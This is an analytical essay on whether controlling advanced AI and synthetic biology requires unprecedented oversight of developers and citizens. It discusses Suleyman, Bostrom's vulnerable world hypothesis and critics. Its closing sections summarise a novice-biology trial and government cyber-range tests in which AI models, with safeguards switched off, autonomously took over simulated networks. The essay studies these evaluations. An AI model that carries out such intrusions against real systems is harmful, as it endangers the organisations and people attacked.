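# Greater oversight of technologists and the public as a condition for managing transformative technologies

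## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Transformative technologies are those that can change how whole societies live and what individuals can do. The two that dominate current debate are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. Both could bring better medicines, cleaner energy and much new wealth, but they could also give small groups or even individuals a capacity for destruction that only states have had until now. Several writers have concluded that the people who build or use these technologies will have to accept more oversight than free societies have known.

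The claim is that societies can manage transformative technologies only if developers and citizens accept oversight without precedent in free countries. Its three parts can each be true or false independently.

1. Necessity: societies cannot manage these technologies without much more oversight.
2. Reach: the oversight has to cover the public as well as companies and laboratories.
3. Consent: people will have to agree to it.

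Necessity fails if other measures are enough, such as vaccines that arrive within weeks or software that resists attack. Even where necessity holds, reach fails if a handful of companies and suppliers control everything dangerous, because a government can then watch only them. Consent is a different kind of condition, because a dictatorship can impose monitoring without it. It matters only to people who want to manage the technology and keep a free society, which is nearly everyone in this debate.

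Someone can accept the conditional and still decide that the oversight would be too great a sacrifice and that society should accept the risks of going without it. The conditional also doesn't imply that oversight would be enough. The phrase "without precedent" needs some qualification, because aircraft makers and drug companies have lived under heavy oversight for decades, and citizens of democracies put up with censorship and rationing in wartime. Extending that kind of control to software, laboratory work and ordinary users, in peacetime and with no end date, would be new.

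### Oversight, regulation, surveillance, licensing

Oversight means watching what people or organisations do, with the power to question, correct or stop them. For example, an aviation inspector can read an airline's maintenance records and ground its planes. Regulation means binding rules backed by penalties, such as the rule that a pharmacist may not sell certain medicines without a prescription. Governments use oversight to find out whether people follow the rules.

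Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people's conduct. Many US states, for instance, keep databases of who receives opioid prescriptions and from which doctor. Surveillance is only one means of oversight. An inspector can check a transport company's maintenance records, for example, without learning anything about its passengers. Licensing requires people to get official permission before they begin an activity, and the authority can later withdraw that permission. In Britain, anyone who wants to own a shotgun must first get a certificate from the police, who can revoke it.

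A licence is a check before an act, while liability applies afterwards: a company whose product injures people pays compensation, and a person who commits a crime goes to prison. Most of ordinary life is governed by liability, and nobody needs permission to sell a ladder. Medicines fall under both systems, since a regulator demands trial evidence before a drug goes on sale and courts hear claims from patients whom it harms anyway. But liability deters only people who have something to lose, and it presupposes that somebody is left to compensate. In a Fortune (2023) report on a technology festival in London, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared advanced AI to boarding a plane that nobody has tested. Much of the case for new oversight is that AI and synthetic biology should be checked in advance, as planes are, instead of being left to liability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made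 this case in its most general form.

### Earlier versions

The argument is older than the current AI systems. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. The essay (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In an interview with Casey Walker, Joy said that a nation, a company, a group or one individual could start a disaster, even by accident.

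Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that researchers would give up the most dangerous lines of work. A promise to do so is worth little unless someone can check it, so he also proposed oversight through a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register (2000) considered this impractical and was more interested in his suggestion that intellectual property rights could serve as a means of control. Joy expected that verification would be needed on an unprecedented scale and would meet strong resistance because it would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. His proposal covered necessity, reach and consent in outline, twenty-three years before the book that made the argument popular.

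The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas had first alarmed Joy, replied to him that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that these technologies were coming whatever anyone decided, and recommended ethical guidelines and "responsible oversight". The two men disagreed about whether research could stop, but much less about whether it needed oversight.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Much of his worry was about a few technically skilled people with access to biotechnology, and he considered whether security might require, at a minimum, a loss of privacy. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral instincts evolved in small groups and suit a world in which one person could do only limited harm. They were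 willing to see liberal democracies watch their citizens more closely, but their distinctive proposal was moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives through education and perhaps, one day, drugs or genetic changes. If that worked, there would be less need for surveillance. But nobody knows how to do it, and the people who most need it would presumably be the least likely to volunteer.

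### Suleyman's containment argument

The best-known recent version of the claim comes from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, so he belongs to the group whose work he wants others to check. The book, written in his voice, centres on containment, meaning the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, Suleyman (2023) generally uses the word to mean guardrails, made up of technical, social and legal measures that reinforce one another. He reserves the idea of sealing something in a box for extreme cases such as an escaped pathogen.

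The argument starts from the historical claim that almost every important technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. According to Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, a consultancy's digest of extracts from the book, Suleyman attributes this to a deliberate policy of non-proliferation, helped by how complex and expensive the weapons are to build. He then names four features of AI and synthetic biology that make them harder to contain.

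Asymmetric impact means that a small actor can do damage far out of proportion to its size, as when a swarm of cheap drones faces a conventional army. An overseer who once had to worry about a few dozen governments now has to worry about anyone with the tools. Suleyman illustrates this with a seminar at which a professor showed that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints strands of DNA to order, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. The professor then said that a single person today could probably kill a billion people. This is a remark by an unnamed speaker, and a claim that large needs more evidence.

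Hyper-evolution refers to the speed of improvement. According to figures Principus takes from the book, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. Laws take years to draft and pass, so regulators tend to write rules for the previous generation of a technology. David van Weel, a NATO official at the same festival as Russell, similarly said in Fortune that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete in two years.

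Omni-use is Suleyman's word for technologies with a very large number of purposes. He writes in *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences* that an AI system that can plan a healthcare system can also plan an invasion. A legislature can ban nerve gas because nerve gas has few other uses, but it cannot ban a general-purpose assistant on the same grounds, so an overseer has to look at what users do with it. Autonomy, the last of the four, means that systems act with less and less human intervention, so an overseer can no longer predict what a system will do from what its operator intended.

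Of these features, asymmetric impact and omni-use are reasons to watch the public, while fast improvement and autonomy are mainly reasons to watch developers, because only they can test a new system before anyone else has it. A reader could accept all four and still doubt that they justify monitoring ordinary people, especially if developers can block the dangerous uses at the source.

Suleyman calls regulation, which governments have used for cars, planes and medicines, essential but insufficient. He argues that it does not stop determined bad actors or accidents, replace the financial incentive to develop a technology, or reduce rivalry between states. To judge how easily a technology can be controlled, he suggests asking how many uses it has, how fast its price is falling and whether safe substitutes exist. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer,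 partly because cheaper and safer alternatives were available. Fighter jets never fell in price the way transistors did. AI looks hard to control on most of these measures, but he thinks its reliance on advanced chips helps in the near term, because those chips depend on specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge.

Suleyman also fears that his own remedy could go too far. He and Bhaskar describe a "narrow path" between a surveillance state and catastrophe through openness, and Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes their warning that "overreach on control is a fast track to dystopia". The slide towards a surveillance state would begin with an attack or a run of smaller failures. The public would demand control, governments would take new powers, checks on those powers would weaken, and the next failure would start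 the process again from a worse position.

Suleyman's book ends with ten steps, several of which concern oversight. In the extracts that Principus gives, only certified developers could produce the most sophisticated AI systems, DNA synthesisers and quantum computers. Their licences would require them to assess risks, keep records and monitor their products in use. Companies that sell access to AI models would run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to establish who a buyer is. All DNA synthesis would be screened, which Suleyman thinks would not unduly curb civil liberties. An international audit authority would sit above the national arrangements, and scientists would no longer publish openly by default.

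Nearly all of this falls on makers and sellers, and an ordinary user would notice little beyond an identity check. But Suleyman also writes that being able to control technology ultimately means being able to control "the people and societies behind it", and identity checks and licences would hardly achieve that. Oversight of the public can take a weak form or a strong one. In the weak form, people go through some checks when they buy access to powerful tools. In the strong form, somebody monitors what people do more generally, whether or not they have bought anything. Suleyman proposes the weak form, and the strong form is much of what he fears.

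He has less to offer on consent. He wants heartfelt commitment from everyone who works on frontier technologies, as well as popular movements and citizen assemblies, but he admits that there is currently no functioning "we" to give consent. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, sees a deeper difficulty in *Containing AI In Open Societies*. He agrees that both giant companies and scattered users need checks, but observes that technologies that spread power widely also erode the legitimacy of any authority that might impose those checks. He would therefore repair democratic institutions first.

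### Reviewers who doubt that it can be done

Suleyman concedes that containment looks impossible but insists that it must be possible. Needing containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs develop this objection in *AI's Wave* (2024), their review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, and find "something deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of the proposals. One proposal they criticise is his call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety. They argue that putting a man on the moon was a hard problem with a clear endpoint, whereas an international safety programme would be more like ending poverty, because the parties disagree about the goal and money does not settle the matter. They also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world.

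Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for Air University, calls most if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. He also thinks the book overstates the threat. Joshua Huminski, in *Keeping AIs in Their Box* (2023), a review for *Diplomatic Courier*, finds the steps generally sensible but expects domestic politics and competition between states to defeat them. Suleyman's tone has varied. In the month the book came out, Fortune (2023) said he regarded the challenge ahead as fairly straightforward.

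Even if these reviewers are right about feasibility, that does not refute the claim that managing transformative technologies requires greater oversight. Oversight might be both necessary and unattainable, in which case the outlook is bad. Worley's complaint about the threat is a stronger objection, because a smaller danger might need only familiar measures.

A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine also disputes that greater oversight is necessary, based on a different reading of history. Governments regulate guns, cars, chemical weapons and electrical wiring. All of these still do harm, but far less than they otherwise would, and the reviewer concludes that regulation is slow and imperfect but often works in the end. If AI and synthetic biology resemble cars, the oversight they need has plenty of precedent. But slow and imperfect control of cars was tolerable because each failure killed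 a few people and left time to improve the rules, so the comparison is a poor guide to a technology whose first serious failure might kill millions.

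## Why might ordinary law and deterrence not be enough?

Every state punishes murder, which deters most people but has never stopped everyone. Societies can live with this because a murderer usually kills one person, and the police can often arrest him afterwards. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if a new technology let the people the law fails to stop destroy whole cities. His paper is the most developed case for preventive policing, which means stopping harmful acts before they happen.

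### The easy nukes case

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom considers this lucky. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

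In this imagined history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If he convinces the US government and it closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what the danger could be and some work it out, while scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would probably lack the political will until several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious to destroy many more. In what he calls the optimistic version, the states that survived would rely on paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions.

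Nobody in 1933 could have ruled this out. The scenario is impossible as far as anyone now knows, but physicists learned that by doing the research. If it had been possible, they would have found out the same way, too late to prevent the discovery.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a drawn ball back in the urn.

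The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

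- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** People and states want many different things. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

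He then sorts the possible black balls by how the damage comes about.

| Vulnerability | Who causes the damage | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | A city-destroying bomb made from household materials | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to do it |
| Safe first strike (Type 2a) | A few powerful states with ordinary motives | Missile submarines become easy to track, so the superpower that strikes first survives | Global governance |
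| Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Huge numbers of people who each do slight harm | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance and, usually, ordinary enforcement |
| Surprising strangelets (Type 0) | Nobody intends any harm | A physics experiment starts a process that destroys the planet | Caution, provided that nobody less careful follows |

Only the "easy nukes" scenario, in which individuals or small groups could easily cause mass destruction, gives a strong reason to monitor the public. In the climate scenario, dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a government can penalise polluters later and let a few escape. In the first-strike scenario, domestic surveillance might even make an attack more likely, because states fought their bloodiest wars when they had strong powers to tax, conscript and propagandise their own people. Someone could therefore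 be sure that there is a technology waiting to be discovered that would by default destroy civilisation, and still see no need to watch ordinary citizens.

Whether a technology counts as "easy nukes" depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to carry out one attack. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

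Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Part of the argument is close to a tautology. A pathogen that vaccines or air filters could neutralise in time is not a black ball, because it would not devastate civilisation by default. Once someone has assumed a technology that anyone can use and no defence can stop, it follows almost automatically that somebody must stop the users, so the hard question is whether such a technology can exist.

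### Secrecy, materials and punishment

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds that each works against some dangers but not in general. Secrecy at best delays the spread of dangerous knowledge, because other people can rediscover what a government has suppressed. He points to avian flu research, where a public dispute over whether to publish certain results drew more attention to them than quiet publication would have. He admits that the evidence is lopsided, since really successful suppression might leave no public trace.

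Controls on materials have a better record. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the American B83 thermonuclear bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought someone who already had plutonium could build a crude bomb using little else that was hard to buy. Much of the world's protection from nuclear terrorism therefore comes from the scarcity of a few materials. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials is an excellent defence where it works, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, like the glass and batteries in his example.

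Deterrence, like liability, works only on people who have something to lose. Bostrom's list of possible attackers includes extortionists as well as people motivated by ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. The threat of prison may well stop an extortionist, who wants to live and spend the money. But Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to be caught, because some would attack anyway.

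The Substack post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is surely right, but how reassuring it is depends on how many people have the means to cause one.

### How many attackers?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. He gives no data for this figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. It can still be used for a rough illustrative calculation, which is not Bostrom's own.

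If all 8 billion people have the means to carry out an attack and one in a million would do so, there are 8,000 attackers. If only 10,000 people have the means, the expected number is 0.01, which means about a 1 per cent chance that the group contains an attacker. With 8,000 attackers each trying once a year, there would be 800,000 attempts in a century. If society can bear only one successful attack in that time, the authorities would have to stop all but one of those attempts.

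| People with access | Expected attackers | Attempts per century | Attempts the authorities can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | All |
| 1 million | 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

No police force comes close to the figure in the last row. Even one that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would let through eight attacks a year.

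Less pessimistic assumptions help, but not enough. If each attacker made only one attempt in an adult life of sixty years, there would be about 130 attempts a year, and the authorities could miss only one in 13,000. If nine in ten attackers also failed through their own incompetence, the authorities could miss about one in 1,300. The calculation also assumes that people with access are a random sample of humanity. Vetting could make them safer than average, but someone who wants to do harm may also seek out a job that provides the means.

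Society can therefore either keep the number of people with access small, or watch everyone who has access and stop nearly every attempt. The first approach mostly involves laboratories, companies and suppliers. If only 10,000 people had access, then on these numbers there would be about one attack a century even with no preventive policing. The second approach becomes necessary only if the first has failed or was never available, so the case for monitoring the public depends on the dangerous capability already being out of anyone's control.

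*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) presents a similar model of how long a civilisation would last if biotechnology gave thousands or millions of individuals the power to end it. John Sotos, a physician, used two parameters, one for biotechnology, which he informed with data from the PubMed database of medical research, and one for psychological and social factors. Even with optimistic values for the second parameter, he found a median survival time of decades to centuries. He also calculated that only one civilisation in 10<sup>24</sup> would remain after 80 times the median. Halving a population 80 times gives the same figure, so the annual risk in his model is in effect constant. A civilisation that developed good defences or restricted access in its first century would escape this result, so the forecast is best read as an estimate of what happens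 if a civilisation does neither.

### Changing people's motives

A society could also try to shrink the apocalyptic residual through moral enhancement, and better psychiatric care or less political extremism might also help somewhat. But Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

He doesn't show the working, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. Given a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that the true figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. This is a log-uniform prior, a probability distribution that gives each power of ten the same weight. From one million to 8 billion is a factor of 8,000, and

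log₁₀ 8,000 ≈ 3.9.

The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is inversely proportional to the number each can kill, so the uncertainty about it also covers 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the original number of attackers was enough and half of them is too few. That band of cases is a factor of two wide, and log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. The share of cases in which halving makes the difference is therefore

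0.30 / 3.9 ≈ 0.08, or about 8 per cent.

The answer would be 5 per cent if the uncertainty covered six powers of ten and 10 per cent if it covered three, which matches Bostrom's range.

In some cases, halving the number of attackers would not keep deaths below the 1.2 billion threshold. If 8,000 successful attackers would each kill a million people, 4,000 would still kill far more than 1.2 billion. But when attacks fall short of the threshold, halving the number of attackers still roughly halves the number of deaths. The result also depends on many people having access. If only 10,000 people have the means, halving the proportion who would attack cuts the chance that one of them is an attacker from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Bostrom makes a related point about the first few years of a new biotechnology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use it and better screening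 of staff would meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Why waiting may not work

Mass surveillance has obvious drawbacks, but Bostrom argues that a government that waits to build it until scientists find a specific black ball may have too little warning. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, whereas a reliable system for monitoring a whole population would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. The danger could even arrive before it is widely recognized, if people deny it or if officials cannot explain it without giving the method away.

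He draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, that a visible danger does not guarantee a prompt response. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament.

One possible compromise is to build the monitoring system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this would create a risk of tyranny, since a later government could switch it on for other purposes. He also suggests that building the system carefully before a crisis might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

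The timing argument is more persuasive for limited checks than for a permanent readiness to watch everyone. Governments can set up laboratory inspections or checks on suppliers at modest cost before they know exactly which discovery will be dangerous. Permanent readiness to watch everyone would cost far more, and the danger it guards against may never appear. Bostrom says that a practical effort might sensibly begin with partial measures in biotechnology, such as background checks and better tracking of equipment, but he warns that these would cover only some scenarios.

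Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and does not conclude whether these measures would be good overall. Readers often take the paper as a recommendation of mass surveillance, partly because it vividly describes a world in which everyone wears a monitoring device.

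### Is small-group destruction increasing?

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the argument in November 2018, after Bostrom had released the paper but before the journal published it. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson accepted that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. But many people in technology were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, and Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

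He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

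This is good evidence against the claim that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball could arrive without any trend before it. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, who said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. A chart of conventional explosives up to 1944 would have supported him. Nielsen argues that people rarely find dangerous weapons by chance and instead use a new understanding of nature to direct their search. We can therefore infer little about what a deliberate search could find from the fact that nobody has stumbled on such a weapon.

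He illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sand and burned everything in its path. Their history without fires would not have been evidence that they were safe, because they had avoided disaster only by not knowing how to cause it.

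A cost-per-death comparison also overlooks the fact that thieves don't pay for development, as a reader pointed out beneath Hanson's post. Someone who copies a published method doesn't pay for it either. Still, all these replies show only that a black ball is possible, not how likely it is. Anyone who wants mass surveillance now because the danger is already growing still needs to provide the data Hanson asked for.

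Hanson also recalls the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. A policy designed for an extreme scenario applies to everyone every day, including in the many possible futures where the scenario never happens. He thinks it is very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that call for more governance against those that call for less, and he wants people to look for new drawbacks of governance as energetically as Bostrom looks for new benefits. Bostrom's best defence is that he presents only one side of the argument and says so. That answers the charge of bias, but the paper alone is not enough to decide on a policy.

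### Could antidotes arrive in time?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could counter an engineered virus without surveillance. Bostrom allows for this in principle, since he says a vulnerability closes when protective technology becomes good enough. Tabarrok goes further and argues for speeding up innovation in general, because the antidote is more likely to appear before the danger or with it if many inventors work at once, and faster work shortens any gap between the two.

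Discovering a vaccine doesn't by itself protect anybody. A company has to manufacture it and health services have to deliver it almost everywhere, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once in one place. Faster innovation brings the discovery sooner but may do much less to speed up manufacturing, distribution and public acceptance, and it also brings dangerous inventions sooner.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how to govern advanced AI, says that deterrence by mutual destruction does not apply in a world where many actors have powerful AI, so defenders have to block each offensive technology directly. This strategy succeeds only if defences work in every relevant domain, including against all weapons of mass destruction. The agenda leaves open what stable success would look like in the long run. It lists surveillance as a possible complement, and asks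 under what conditions surveillance could work and how to limit abuse and the loss of privacy. The case for surveillance is therefore weaker where defences are cheap and quick, but it remains for any danger against which nobody has a defence.

Tabarrok also objects that a government with the power to prevent a disaster may not use it for that purpose. States already subsidise activities that harm their own citizens, and a state strong enough to stop every attacker could itself become a catastrophe. This objection seriously weakens the claim that surveillance would be sufficient, but not the narrower claim that something like it would be necessary if everyone already had access to a black ball.

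### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom treats invention too much like a random draw. Technologies depend on one another, so he thinks researchers should be able to map which inventions lead to which, as players of strategy games do. They could then identify Bostrom's "black balls" in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone who sees thousands of unknown parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together.

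Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests that there may be signs that a technology is dangerous before anyone invents it, and he recommends slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research. But a map of dangerous technologies would also guide anyone who wanted to build them, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing hazardous information. If the map showed that a line of research led to an easy way of killing millions, somebody would also have to make sure that no laboratory pursued it. Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research needed verification for the same reason. Mapping might spare the general public from monitoring, but it would require watching researchers more closely.

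Ćirković expects critics to say that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. He replies by listing achievements that were wrongly declared impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, claimed that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples also support the critics. Wright knew as much about aeroplanes as anyone alive and still misjudged how they would develop, which is a reason to doubt that experts could draw a reliable map.

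Ćirković's second proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalises a significant part of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Neither the novel nor the scholarship on totalitarianism he cites establishes how many such people there are. His worry about a vicious circle still deserves attention, because universal surveillance could alienate some people and so create new attackers. If it raised the residual in the earlier calculation from one person in a million to two, there would be 16,000 would-be attackers, and the authorities would have to stop all but one in 1.6 million attempts.

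## How large is the danger now, and could better defences meet it?

The case for watching ordinary people depends on how many of them could cause mass harm if they tried. Nobody can count them directly, but researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps beginners do laboratory work and attackers attack computer networks. So far the evidence is much stronger for networks.

### Beginners in the laboratory

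*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with risky kinds of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

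Participants succeeded if they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

The models did help with parts of the work. Among people who had them, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't, and they did so about six days sooner. People with the models also got further through almost all the steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their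 most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 per cent without and 27 per cent with. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it can't show that they made no difference.

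Nine beginners completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. But the researchers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the steps into a whole project, so the study doesn't show that one beginner in seventeen could make a virus alone.

Developers have been more cautious about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The trial included models from the Opus 4 series. Its finding is compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic had not demonstrated the danger, only failed to rule it out. Much of the evidence in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, comes from tests on a computer. Hong and colleagues, citing 2026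 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that high scores on such tests may overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory. They also warn against treating their own trial as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. By bioerror Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He expected that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he thought rules against it would be about as enforceable as drug laws. Pinker replied that people overestimate the odds of any disaster they can easily imagine.

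Covid-19 then easily exceeded the threshold of a million casualties, so the bet depended on where the virus came from. Rees had won if it escaped during research, and Pinker had won if it spread to humans from animals with no laboratory involved. The deadline passed without a settlement. In June 2021 the New Statesman published Rees and Pinker's *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021) under the question of whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

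We can infer little from one bet over four years about how likely such disasters are. The dispute over its outcome is more informative, because it shows that experts can disagree about whether anyone was responsible even after a million people have died. Courts can hardly punish a culprit whose existence is in doubt, which is another weakness of relying on liability. If Rees was right about the origin, the people at fault were probably professional researchers. That would be a reason to inspect laboratories more closely, but not to monitor the public.

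### Attacks on computer networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

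This network was an easy target because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

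Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many important caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond, and one Windows defence was turned off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

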